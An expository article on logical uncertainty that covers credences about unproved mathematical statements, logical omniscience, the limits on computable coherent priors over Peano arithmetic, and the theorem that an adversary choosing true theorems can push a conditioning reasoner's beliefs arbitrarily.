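# How reasoners who update their beliefs about mathematics can be exploited

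## Degrees of belief about unproved mathematics

Mathematicians hold opinions about statements that nobody has proved. Many think the twin prime conjecture (infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2) is probably true, and a partial result can make them more confident. A degree of belief written as a number from 0 to 1 is called a credence, and the study of how a reasoner should hold and revise credences about mathematics is called logical uncertainty. One problem in this field is that a reasoner can be manipulated. New theorems change its credences, so whoever chooses which theorems it sees, and in what order, can influence what it believes. The theorems may be chosen by an adversary, or by the reasoner itself when it decides what to try to prove next.

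Suppose a mathematician has credence 0.8 in a conjecture A, and thinks that if A is true, a second statement B has only an even chance of being true. A colleague then shows her a correct proof that A implies B. The proof rules out the possibility that A is true and B is false, which accounted for half of her confidence in A, though it doesn't show that either statement is false.

| Possibility | Credence before the proof | Credence after |
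|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| A true, B false | 0.40 | 0 |
| A false, B true | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| A and B both false | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Her credence in A falls from 0.80 to 0.67, while her credence in B rises from 0.45 to 0.75. The example in the literature is the Banach–Tarski paradox, the theorem that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Its proof uses the axiom of choice, the principle that one can pick a member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets. Abram Demski remarks in the research post *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that learning of the paradox may reduce a person's belief in the axiom. The theorem is correct, and the person who hears of it has made no mistake.

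The table uses conditioning, the standard Bayesian update. After learning t, the new credence in x is the old credence in "x and t" divided by the old credence in t. Here t is "A implies B", which fails only in the second row, so its old credence was 0.60. The old credence in "A and t" was 0.40, so the new credence in A is 0.40 divided by 0.60, or about 0.67. The change is clearer in the odds of A, which are the credence in A divided by the credence in "not A". They were 0.8 to 0.2, or 4, before the proof and 2 after it. The proof halved the odds because it removed half of her credence in A and none of her credence in "not A".

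Conditioning can also raise credence in a mathematical statement without a proof of it. In a comment under Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), the philosopher David Corfield imagines someone who has worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that with the height set to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. A correct formula must pass this test, and Corfield assigns a probability of 0.1 to the formula being wrong but passing by luck. The new credence is therefore 0.5 divided by 0.6, or about 83%. The person already knew the area of a ring and learned only that the formula agrees with it, which anyone could have found by thinking.

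### Peano arithmetic

Precise results need a definite body of mathematics, usually Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Work on the subject assumes that PA is consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from it. A theorem of PA is a sentence that has a proof from the axioms, such as "7 × 13 = 91". A refutable sentence is one whose negation is a theorem, such as "91 is prime". An undecidable sentence is neither a theorem nor refutable. The classic example is the arithmetical sentence expressing that PA is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that PA cannot prove this sentence if PA is consistent, and PA does not refute it either, because the axioms are true of the natural numbers.

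A reasoner often cannot tell whether a mathematical sentence is a theorem or refutable. A long enough calculation will settle whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, so that claim is one or the other, but few people could say which. A reasoner can still give such a claim a credence, or degree of belief. Yuan observes that most people would give each possible value of the 10^100th digit of π a credence of about 1/10, although no randomness is involved. Before testing any divisors, a sensible credence that a large number N is prime is about 1/ln(N), or roughly 1 in 230 for numbers around 10^100.

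### Logical omniscience

Standard probability theory forbids the "before" column of the table. If A implies B, then A cannot be true while B is false, so the second row must contain 0 even before anyone finds the proof. In general, a statement can never be more probable than its consequences. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) apply this law to the digit of π just mentioned in *Logical Induction*. If that digit is a 7, then the claim that it is a 7 is provable and so follows from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner immediately gives credence 1 to every logical consequence of what it is certain of. Corfield points out in *Bayesianism in Mathematics* that an ideal reasoner had to think Fermat's Last Theorem at least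 as probable as the axioms from which it follows, even before Andrew Wiles proved it.

A logically omniscient reasoner learns nothing from proofs. In *Bayesianism in Math* (2021), the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains that probability theory spreads credence over possible worlds, which for mathematics would have to be structures in which the axioms hold. A theorem is true in all of these structures, so it has probability 1. An undecidable sentence is true in some and false in others, so its probability can lie between 0 and 1, but no theorem can change it, because conditioning on a statement with probability 1 leaves all other probabilities the same. An adversary could not mislead such a reasoner by showing it theorems, because it would already have taken them all into account. Shalizi concludes that the Bayesian agent is a very bad model of a human mathematician, and he complains that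 Corfield, who wants to drop omniscience, does not say what should replace the standard theory.

One argument for accepting omniscience anyway treats credences as betting prices. According to Pettigrew's *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020), someone with credence p in X must be willing to pay any amount below p dollars for a ticket worth $1 if X is true and nothing otherwise. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a person has credence 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation. A bookmaker sells him a ticket on each for a total of $1.02. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so he is certain to lose two cents. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable at the person's own credences but together certain to lose. The same reasoning seems to apply to anyone who is unsure of a theorem. A person with credence 0.9 in "7 × 13 =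 91" would sell for 90 cents a ticket that is certain to pay $1, and so lose ten cents.

In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), Ian Hacking pointed out that, on the standard theory, somebody who has to risk money on a remote digit of π ought to compute the digit first, even if the computation costs more than the prize. His solution, which Pettigrew develops, is to read "whatever the truth is" as covering only the possibilities that the person has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. Pettigrew gives the example of a first-year logic student who has to check Peirce's Law, ((p → q) → p) → p, with a four-row truth table. The formula is a logical truth, but the student is surely not irrational to be unsure of it at the first row and to grow more confident with each completed row. A bet against the formula is certain to lose, but the student cannot see that until the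 table is finished.

Daniel Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) addresses a puzzle due to Clark Glymour. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravitation by showing that it explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had established the irregularity more than half a century before, so it already had credence 1, and conditioning on it could not make the theory more probable. Garber argues that Einstein became more confident because he discovered that his theory entailed the irregularity, a discovery that a logically omniscient Einstein could not have made. Garber also found it absurd to consider someone more irrational for not knowing the smallest prime above a million than for not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

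Garber considered two ways in which a Bayesian might learn a logical fact such as "h entails e". One is to set the credence in e given h to 1 and then adjust the other credences to make them coherent again. But the adjustment can raise, lower or preserve the credence in h, and if e is old evidence, its credence given h is already 1, so there is nothing to adjust. Garber preferred the other way, which is to condition on the sentence "h entails e". This requires the sentence to have a credence below 1 beforehand. He therefore treated it as an unanalysed unit, like a single letter in a truth table, and required only that anyone certain of both h and "h entails e" be certain of e. He proved that some credences meet these conditions and give every such entailment sentence, apart from one trivial kind, a value strictly between 0 and 1.

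Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style* that repairs of this kind cannot solve the puzzle of old evidence, and that a classical Bayesian solution exists. Even if he is right, a reasoner that learns theorems by conditioning on them must start out less than certain of them. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* raises a more basic objection, using the example of a chess player who overlooks that his move allows mate in two. The player knew where each piece could go, and an explanation would tell him nothing new, so he had the information but failed to put it together. This is plausible as an account of human minds. It matters less for manipulation, where the reasoner is usually an algorithm that returns a number for any sentence, because we can study how those numbers change without settling what a person knew all along.

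### An adversary who tells only the truth

Now imagine a different colleague, who wants to manipulate the mathematician's beliefs and can work out her credence in any sentence. To lower her credence in A, he looks for consequences of A that she doubts and shows her proofs that A implies them. If she gives each consequence only an even chance, supposing A, then the first proof lowers the odds of A from 4 to 2, the second to 1 and the third to 1/2. To raise her credence in some other statement, he looks for things that imply it, just as the proof in the table raised B. The consequences he uses to lower her credence in A need not be false, as long as she doubts them. A reader's comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn presentation of the subject, explains that if he could prove that A implies B and also refute B, he would have disproved A, and she would be right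 to abandon it.

Demski calls an adversary a troll if he can compute a reasoner's credences and tries to manipulate them by telling it only truths. If the reasoner learns by conditioning and an algorithm can simulate it, a troll can lead it into what Demski's follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, calls "nearly-arbitrary beliefs". The troll does not run out of useful truths, because no algorithm that always halts can accept every theorem and reject every refutable sentence.

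The harm can lie in the beliefs themselves. If A is undecidable, no proof will ever settle it, and the troll can push the reasoner's credence in it up and down forever. Demski argues that this matters even if opinions about undecidable sentences don't, because the method also works on many sentences that have a proof or refutation nobody has found yet. A reasoner can therefore be badly wrong about a theorem right up to the day it is proved. His main worry is that a reasoner could do the same thing to itself by searching for proofs in an unlucky order.

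A certain loss of money is a different harm from wildly swinging credences. The man with two credences of 0.51 loses his two cents without being shown a theorem, while a reasoner whose credences swing wildly loses nothing if it never bets. A troll who trades can cause both harms. He buys a ticket on A from the reasoner when its credence is 0.2, shows it a few well-chosen theorems, and sells the ticket back when its credence is 0.8, making 60 cents whether A is true or false. He can do this because he knows which theorems are coming and the reasoner does not. Philosophers dispute whether such a loss counts against the loser. Corfield thinks it does not, because people who know more than you will take your money whether the bet is on mathematics, physics or the date of the next election.

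## How consistent a computable reasoner can be

No algorithm that always halts can output "yes" for every theorem of PA and "no" for every refutable sentence, even if either output is acceptable for the undecidable sentences. Logicians call this fact recursive inseparability. It ensures that a troll never runs out of useful theorems, and it also limits how consistent a computable reasoner's credences can be.

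The natural way to attempt the task is to search for proofs. Given a sentence, a program can go through all PA proofs in order of length and stop when it finds a proof of the sentence or of its negation. The program gets every theorem and every refutable sentence right, but it runs forever on an undecidable sentence. To always halt, it would need a rule for when to give up and guess, and any such rule produces a wrong output for some sentence that PA proves or refutes.

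### The proof of inseparability

Suppose there were an algorithm D that always halts, outputs "yes" for every theorem, and outputs "no" for every refutable sentence. The proof constructs a sentence G that is true exactly when D outputs "no" for G.

The construction has to express facts about programs in the language of arithmetic. Each formula, each program, and the record of each finished run can be encoded as a number, so "D outputs 'no' for sentence number n" becomes a statement about numbers. Whenever D does output "no" for that sentence, PA proves the statement, because the proof only has to check the record of the run line by line.

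Now let B(x) be the formula "D outputs 'no' for the sentence made by putting the number x into formula number x". This formula has a code number, b. Putting b into B gives the sentence G, which means "D outputs 'no' for the sentence made by putting b into formula number b". Formula number b is B, so that sentence is G itself. PA proves that G is equivalent to "D outputs 'no' for G".

D always halts, so it outputs something for G.

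- If D outputs "no", PA can check the run and prove that D outputs "no" for G. That statement is equivalent to G, so G is a theorem, and D should have output "yes".
- If D outputs "yes", PA can check the run and prove that D does not output "no" for G. That refutes G, so D should have output "no".

D is wrong in both cases, so no such algorithm exists.

The proof works by predicting D's output and doing the opposite. A mechanical recipe turns D's program into G. A programmer could patch D to give the correct output for G, but the recipe would then yield a new sentence on which the patched program fails. Extra computing time doesn't help either, since the proof assumes only that D eventually halts. The result also implies Gödel's discovery that PA has undecidable sentences, because without them the proof-searching program would always halt and do what D was supposed to do.

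*Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) restates this fact, citing a 1958 paper by Raymond Smullyan, and applies it to question-answering systems that may decline to answer. It follows that no computable system can answer correctly about every theorem and every refutable sentence while abstaining only on the rest. The result depends on the theory, and Imamura notes that it does not apply to arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, because an algorithm can decide every sentence of that theory.

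### From yes and no to credences

PA-coherence requires credences to obey the probability laws and to be 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence. No computable credence function is PA-coherent, because no algorithm can separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. If an algorithm returned an exact credence for every sentence, above 1/2 for each theorem and below 1/2 for each refutable sentence, we could separate them by answering "yes" when the credence is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise.

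The failure means that either some theorem has credence 1/2 or less, or some refutable sentence has credence 1/2 or more. If the credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1, some theorem has credence 1/2 or less in the second case too, because the negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem.

The argument needs a small repair when an algorithm can give credences only approximately. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) defines real-valued functions through a procedure that takes a sentence and a number n and returns a fraction within 2^−n of the true value. If the approximations stay close to 1/2, they may never show which side of 1/2 the credence is on. Some credences that can be approximated this way get around the result as stated. Suppose a theorem whose shortest proof has n symbols gets credence 1/2 + 2^−n, a refutable sentence whose shortest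 refutation has n symbols gets 1/2 − 2^−n, and every undecidable sentence gets exactly 1/2. An algorithm can find any of these credences to within 2^−n by searching all proofs of up to n symbols and returning 1/2 if none of them proves or refutes the sentence.

These credences are on the correct side of 1/2 for every theorem and every refutable sentence, but are of little use because a theorem with a long proof looks just like an undecidable sentence. The task becomes impossible again if there must be a gap between the credences of theorems and those of refutable sentences. If every theorem had credence at least 2/3 and every refutable sentence at most 1/3, approximating the credences to within 1/10 would tell the two apart, which no algorithm can always do. PA-coherence requires theorems to have credence 1 and refutable sentences 0, so no computable reasoner can achieve it.

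A computable credence function that obeys the probability laws as far as truth tables can check must give some theorems credences far below 1/2. Some theorem t₁ has credence at most 1/2. If that credence is not already 0, conditioning on t₁ gives new credences that are also computable and obey the same laws, so another theorem t₂ has credence at most 1/2 given t₁. The sentence "t₁ and t₂" is also a theorem, and its original credence is at most 1/4. After ten rounds, the conjunction of the ten theorems has an original credence below one in a thousand, and more rounds can bring the bound as close to 0 as we like. With approximate credences, each round may only multiply the bound by 2/3, but it still shrinks towards 0.

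One standard penalty for a forecast is the negative logarithm of the credence it gave to what turned out to be true. Under this rule, a computable reasoner who forecasts mathematics must receive arbitrarily large penalties. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* recalls a remark that "all mathematicians go to Bayesian hell", which refers to a result of this kind.

### What truth tables can check

A computable reasoner must therefore meet a weaker requirement than PA-coherence. The table compares three requirements by which credences each allows for sample sentences and how hard each is to meet. The last row adds Gaifman's condition, which ties the credence in a general statement to the credences in its instances.

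| Requirement | "Every x equals x" is equivalent to "every y equals y" | The 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 | PA is consistent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional coherence | Anything from 0 to 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 | Truth tables |
| PA-coherence | 1 | 1 if true, 0 if false | Anything from 0 to 1 | A computation that is correct only in the limit |
| PA-coherence with Gaifman's condition | 1 | 1 if true, 0 if false | 1 | No formula of arithmetic can define the credences |

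Propositional coherence requires credences to obey the probability laws as far as can be checked with truth tables. It depends only on the meanings of "and", "or", "not" and "implies". It treats simple equations and sentences that begin with "every" or "some" as unanalysed units, as Garber did with his entailment sentences.

In a simple example, an imaginary fair coin toss decides whether each unit is true. The credence in a compound sentence is then the fraction of rows of its truth table in which it is true. If A and B are different units, "A or B" gets 3/4 and "A or not A" gets 1. An algorithm can compute these credences exactly. No theorem of PA gets credence 0, because a sentence false in every row is a contradiction, and PA does not prove contradictions.

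Such credences can fail to reflect even simple logical equivalences. "Every x equals x" and "every y equals y" differ only in the letter chosen for the variable, but they are separate units in a truth table. The coin-tossing reasoner gives each credence 1/2, and also gives only 1/2 to the claim that they are equivalent. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* uses this pair to illustrate what a reasoner loses by treating quantified sentences as opaque.

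Propositional coherence is also too demanding in one respect. It is computable in principle, but achieving it may take far longer than any real reasoner has. A propositionally coherent reasoner must know at once whether a sentence is true in every row of its truth table. The table for a sentence with n units has 2ⁿ rows, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 units. The research post *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* objects that this requirement rules out uncertainty about hard logical puzzles of this sort, although such uncertainty plainly exists.

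### PA-coherence in the limit

A reasoner that cannot be PA-coherent at any finite stage can still approach PA-coherence. A complete consistent extension of PA is a set of sentences that contains every theorem of PA, contains exactly one of each sentence and its negation, and from which no contradiction follows. Haim Gaifman proved in 1964 that PA-coherent credences always correspond to a probability distribution over such extensions, with the credence in a sentence equal to the total probability of the extensions that contain it.

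*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) builds such an extension at random. A simple grammar generates random sentences, so that shorter theories are more likely to come up. The process keeps each new sentence that is consistent with everything kept so far, discards the rest, and continues forever. The prior credence in a sentence is the probability that the process eventually keeps it. Demski's process starts with no axioms, but it can also start with the axioms of PA.

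In that case the process never keeps a refutable sentence. It never discards a theorem, and every theorem is certain to come up eventually, so every theorem gets credence 1. "PA is consistent" has some chance of coming up before anything that conflicts with it, and so does its negation. The credence of "PA is consistent" is therefore strictly between 0 and 1.

No algorithm can run this process exactly, because no algorithm can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. A search for a contradiction stops if one exists and otherwise goes on forever. The process needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program will ever stop.

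Demski's approximation replaces the oracle with a time limit. To estimate the credence in A, the algorithm draws random sentences until it gets either A or "not A". After each draw, it searches for contradictions for a fixed time and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. It repeats this process many times, with a longer time limit in each run, and records how often A came up first. Every contradiction can be found in a finite time, so the recorded fraction converges to the true credence.

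But nobody can say in advance how long this will take. A refutable sentence may look as acceptable as an undecidable one until the search reaches its shortest refutation. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* distinguishes credences like these, which a computation can reach only in the limit, from those it can compute to a given accuracy within a time known beforehand. A reasoner could instead start with only propositional coherence and learn the rest. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior of this kind that becomes fully coherent in the limit if the reasoner is eventually told every logical truth.

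Mercier and colleagues determine how close to computable a PA-coherent prior can be. They were following up a programme of the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wanted a theory of inductive reasoning with a language rich enough for science and probabilities that could serve as the design of a learning machine. Their term for PA-coherent credences is "deductively closed", and they prove two theorems about them:

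- There are deductively closed credences that are Δ₂-definable, which means that an algorithm can produce a sequence of guesses converging to each one.
- There are no deductively closed credences that are Σ₁-definable or Π₁-definable, which would mean that an algorithm could approach each one from below or from above.

The construction for the first theorem goes through a list of all sentences and adds each one to the theorems of PA, unless the sentences already there refute it, in which case it adds the negation. The result is a complete consistent extension of PA. Every sentence in the extension gets credence 1, and every other sentence gets 0. A formula of arithmetic can define these credences, but no algorithm can compute them.

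A reasoner whose credences are all 0 or 1 cannot change them by conditioning, so Mercier and colleagues take a weighted mixture of several such extensions, each constructed from a different set of possible observations. The same method works within pure arithmetic. If one extension starts with "PA is consistent" and has a weight of 0.7, and another starts with its negation and has a weight of 0.3, the credence in the consistency of PA is 0.7. This prior can be updated on evidence, but it still isn't computable.

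For the second theorem, Mercier and colleagues show that anyone who could compute PA-coherent credences could also compute a complete consistent extension of PA. They would go through the sentences one at a time and accept either the sentence or its negation, choosing one that keeps the credence in everything accepted so far above 0. This procedure would accept every theorem and reject every refutable sentence, which no algorithm can do.

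Credences that an algorithm can approach only from one side are no easier to obtain than computable ones. A lower bound of 0.6 on the credence in "not A" is also an upper bound of 0.4 on the credence in A. An algorithm that keeps improving its lower bounds for both sentences could therefore compute the credence in A to any accuracy.

Mercier and colleagues object that the algorithm for the Δ₂ prior never offers a guarantee about how far its current guess is from the truth, or even whether the guess is too high or too low. Statisticians also use methods that are correct only in the limit, but they usually know something about how quickly those methods converge. This is a serious objection to using the Δ₂ prior in practice, since the early guesses may be worthless, but it does not show that every algorithm that approaches PA-coherence must make worthless guesses along the way.

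### Inductive coherence

Convergence alone does not restrict what a reasoner believes before a proof arrives. The reasoner could give a claim about a long computation a credence of 0.01 until the computation finished and then switch to 1. Requiring credence 1 at stage n for every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols does not help, because a theorem's credence could still be arbitrary until n reached the length of its shortest proof. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) instead looks for requirements on the approximations themselves.

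Their approach considers sequences of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a program can write down quickly, reaching φₙ in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Let Mₙ(φ) be the reasoner's credence in φ at stage n. The reasoner is inductively coherent if it meets the following conditions:

1. Its credence in a fixed contradiction tends to 0.
2. If PA proves that each φₙ implies φₙ₊₁, then Mₙ(φₙ) converges.
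3. If PA proves for each n that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) tends to 1.

The second and third conditions apply only to sequences that a program can write down quickly. The third is the most powerful. Such a sequence might consist of theorems, such as correct statements about the outputs of ever longer computations. Each theorem can be grouped with two copies of a contradiction, so that exactly one of the three sentences is true. The credence in the contradiction tends to 0, so the third condition forces the credence in the nth theorem at stage n to tend to 1. The reasoner comes to trust the theorems even if their shortest proofs grow too fast for it ever to keep up by searching for them.

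Similar arguments show that the reasoner must learn to give nearly equal credences to provably equivalent sentences when a program can quickly write down the pairs. The requirement also implies PA-coherence in the limit. A program that writes down the same sentence repeatedly counts as quick, so the reasoner's credence in each sentence must converge to a limit. By the third condition, these limits must obey the probability laws.

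To show that the requirement can be met, Garrabrant and colleagues modify the Demski prior. Their process draws random programs instead of random sentences and reads each program's output as a list of claims. It accepts the whole list if the list is consistent with what it has already accepted. The post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes the same modification, whose exact form again needs a halting oracle. The approximation uses only the first n axioms at stage n, with limited program runs and a limited search for contradictions. A program that outputs only theorems never conflicts with PA. Given enough draws, the process will almost certainly pick it and accept its claims long before it can find all their proofs.

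The conditions don't specify how large n must be before the credences are reasonable, and the time needed to compute a single credence may grow exponentially or faster. They also don't require the reasoner to give 1/10 to the claim that the 10^100th digit of π is a 7, because they concern what PA can prove, not how often similar claims have turned out true. Garrabrant and colleagues later introduced algorithms called logical inductors in *Logical Induction*, which also reach PA-coherence in the limit.

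### Gaifman's condition

PA-coherence leaves open what to believe about undecidable sentences. One might expect the credence in "every number has property F" to depend on the credences in "0 has F", "1 has F" and so on, and Gaifman's condition specifies how. The credence in "some number has F" must be the limit, as n grows, of the credences in "0 has F, or 1 has F, ..., or n has F". Likewise, the credence in "every number has F" must be the limit of the credences in "0 has F, and 1 has F, ..., and n has F".

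Gaifman's condition has drastic consequences. The sentence "PA is consistent" amounts to "no number is the code of a proof of a contradiction". For any particular number, PA can prove that it isn't such a code, so a PA-coherent reasoner is certain of every instance. Gaifman's condition then forces credence 1 in the general statement, even though PA cannot prove it. The same reasoning extends to sentences with any number of alternations of "every" and "some". Mercier and colleagues prove that PA-coherent credences satisfying Gaifman's condition must give credence 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

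Such credences are much further from computable than the Δ₂ prior. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out the true sentences of arithmetic. A formula that defined these credences would pick out the true sentences as those with credence 1. So these credences can't be defined in arithmetic, even as the limit of a sequence of guesses.

Gaifman and Marc Snir encountered this problem in 1982, in a framework meant for scientific as well as mathematical statements. The interpretations it allows all use the ordinary natural numbers and differ only on empirical matters. Their credences satisfy three conditions: every sentence that is true under all allowed interpretations gets credence 1, the credence that one of two incompatible sentences is true is the sum of their credences, and Gaifman's condition holds. Mercier and colleagues show that no credences satisfying these conditions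 are definable in arithmetic.

Dropping Gaifman's condition doesn't help, because it already follows from the other two when every interpretation uses the ordinary numbers. Avoiding the problem requires replacing truth in the natural numbers with provability in PA, which leads back to PA-coherence. Gaifman and Snir's solution was to call credences definable if a formula of arithmetic could define them for simple empirical sentences that don't contain "every" or "some", since those credences determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues reply that this gives up the reason for including arithmetic in the language, because the definition no longer covers the mathematical statements.

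Gaifman's condition also limits what a reasoner can learn. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) shows that the condition conflicts with giving positive probability to every sentence that is true under some interpretation, though it is compatible with a weaker version of that rule. In arithmetic, PA cannot refute "PA is inconsistent", but Gaifman's condition gives that sentence credence 0, which conditioning can never raise.

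A computable reasoner cannot aim for the easier part of Gaifman's condition and ignore the rest. *New report* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a result by Will Sawin and Abram Demski about computable credences that converge to belief in every true statement of the form "every number passes this test", where an algorithm can carry out the test. Under some further assumptions, such credences must come to disbelieve certain true statements that add a "some" to this form.

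For future work, Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring only that a reasoner who has learned both A and "A implies B" be certain of B. Propositional coherence already guarantees this, since B is true in every row of a truth table where both are true. The requirement is close to the condition Garber imposed on his entailment sentences. The coin-tossing reasoner satisfies it, and an algorithm can compute that reasoner's credences exactly. But the reasoner starts out knowing almost nothing about PA and has to learn the rest from theorems, and a troll can choose which ones it sees.

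## Moving a Bayesian's beliefs with chosen true theorems

A troll can easily manipulate the coin-tossing reasoner. The reasoner has credence 1/2 in the twin prime conjecture, which counts as a single unit because it begins with "every" when written in the language of arithmetic. Suppose the troll shows it the theorem "if the twin prime conjecture is true, then every a equals a". The second half is trivial, but the reasoner treats it as another unit with credence 1/2. Conditioning on the theorem removes half of the reasoner's credence in the conjecture and none of its credence in the negation, so the odds of the conjecture fall from 1 to 1/2. The troll then shows it theorems with the same first half but ending in "every b equals b", "every c equals c" and so on. Each ending is a separate unit, so each theorem halves the odds again. After ten theorems, the reasoner's credence in the conjecture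 is 1/1025, or about 0.001. Theorems of the form "if the twin prime conjecture is false, then every k equals k" raise it again.

A programmer could fix this weakness by making the reasoner ignore which letter stands for a variable. The troll would then need less trivial theorems, but he can always find some. The proof of this is mainly Scott Garrabrant's, who is also the first author of *Logical Induction*. Demski published it in 2016 as Theorem 3 of *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. The post is now dated January 2018, but Demski's follow-up is from May 2016.

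The theorem concerns reasoners that meet four conditions:

1. An algorithm can compute their credences.
2. The credences are propositionally coherent.
3. The credences are weakly non-dogmatic, meaning that no theorem of PA has credence 0.
4. When someone shows the reasoner a theorem, it conditions on that theorem.

For any sentence with a credence strictly between 0 and 1, a troll can choose theorems that push this credence as close to 0 or 1 as he likes.

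### Halving and doubling the odds

To lower the reasoner's credence in x, the troll first needs a theorem t for which P(t given x), the credence the reasoner would have in t after conditioning on x, is at most 1/2.

Such a theorem always exists. Since P(x) is above 0, an algorithm can compute P(s given x) for any sentence s by dividing P(s and x) by P(x). The credences given x are therefore computable, and they are also propositionally coherent. Any such credences must assign some theorem a probability of 1/2 or less, because otherwise the threshold 1/2 would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. This holds even if x is refutable.

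The troll now shows the reasoner the sentence "x implies t", which is also a theorem, since anything implies a theorem. This sentence is true whenever x is false, but when x is true, it is true exactly when t is. Conditioning on it therefore changes the odds of x from P(x)/P(not x) to P(x and t)/P(not x). This multiplies the odds by P(t given x), which is at most 1/2, so they fall by at least half.

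Suppose x has credence 0.5 and t has credence 0.4 whether or not x is true. The second column of numbers shows the effect of learning "x implies t", and the third shows the effect of then learning t.

| Possibility | At the start | After "x implies t" | After t as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and t both true | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| x true, t false | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| x false, t true | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
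| x and t both false | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0 |
| **Total credence in x** | **0.50** | **0.29** | **0.50** |

The new credence in x is 0.2 divided by 0.7, or about 0.29. Learning t afterwards returns the credence to its original value, because in this example t is equally likely whether or not x is true. The troll therefore needs the reasoner to learn the implication without learning t. A human mathematician would often notice t anyway, since the easiest proof of "x implies t" is to prove t and add one line. The theorem assumes that the reasoner conditions only on the sentence it sees, so it does not cover a reasoner that also conditions on every line of the proof.

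Showing the reasoner t alone would be a less reliable way to lower the credence in x. Learning t multiplies the odds of x by P(t given x)/P(t given not x), which can be more than 1. If t had credence 0.4 given x and 0.2 given "not x", learning t would double the odds of x.

To raise the credence in x, the troll does the same thing to "not x". He finds a theorem u whose credence given "not x" is at most 1/2 and shows the reasoner "not x implies u". This removes at least half of the credence in "not x" and none of the credence in x, so the odds of x at least double. The post gets the same effect with a refutable sentence c and the theorem "c implies x", and loosely describes the result as inflating the odds "by half".

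### Repeating the step

After conditioning, the reasoner's credences are still computable and propositionally coherent, so the troll can look for another theorem and repeat the step. Ten halvings take even odds to 1 to 1,024, a credence of about 0.001. Twenty doublings then take the odds to 1,024 to 1, a credence of about 0.999.

The reasoner finds the second sequence far more surprising than the first. If each theorem exactly halves the odds, its initial credence that the first ten are all true is slightly above 1/2, because they would all be true automatically if x were false. After seeing them, it is almost certain that x is false, and its credence that the next twenty theorems are all true is only 1/1,024. The troll picks these twenty because they are theorems that the reasoner doubts. If he had picked sentences at random, without checking whether they were theorems, the reasoner would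 have had good reason to expect at least one of the twenty to be false.

*You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* points out that a weaker troll need not halve the odds every time, as long as the product of the factors by which its theorems multiply the odds tends to 0. For example, theorems that multiply the odds by 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on have less and less effect, but after n of them the odds are 1/(n + 1) of their original value. By contrast, the factors 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on approach 1 so quickly that the odds never fall below half their original value.

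The argument also covers reasoners whose credences an algorithm can only approximate. The troll may not be able to tell whether a credence is just above or just below 1/2, but he can always find a theorem that multiplies the odds by 0.7 or less. Twenty such theorems take even odds below 1 in 1,024.

### What the troll has to compute

The troll needs a program that lists the theorems of PA and a way to find the reasoner's credence in any sentence, either by running a copy of the reasoner's program or by asking it. He computes P(t given x) for each theorem t in turn and stops when he finds a value of 1/2 or less. He then shows the reasoner "x implies t" and adds this sentence to a record of what the reasoner has learned, so that he can compute its new credences for the next search.

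The troll does not need to know whether x is true or whether PA can settle it. He also needs no mathematical insight, because a blind search through the list is certain to succeed. But the search may take a very long time. The proof shows that a suitable theorem exists by deriving a contradiction from its absence, so it gives no useful estimate of how far down the list the theorem will be. The search is very short against the coin-tossing reasoner, but it could be much longer against a reasoner that already recognised many theorems.

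### Swings without end

A troll who wants to push the credence in x up and down forever must never let it reach exactly 0 or 1, because conditioning cannot change either value. He could make this mistake if x is refutable. In that case "not x" is a theorem, and its credence given x is 0, so it passes the test of being at most 1/2. But "x implies not x" is equivalent to "not x", so showing it to the reasoner would fix the credence in x at 0. The troll therefore has to choose a theorem whose credence given x is small but above 0.

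The same thing can happen when x is undecidable if the reasoner is certain, without proof, that x conflicts with some theorem. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* avoids the problem by assuming that x is undecidable and that credences are above 0 unless coherence forces them to be 0. The coin-tossing reasoner satisfies the second assumption. No set of theorems can contradict an undecidable sentence or its negation, so this reasoner's credence in such a sentence stays strictly between 0 and 1.

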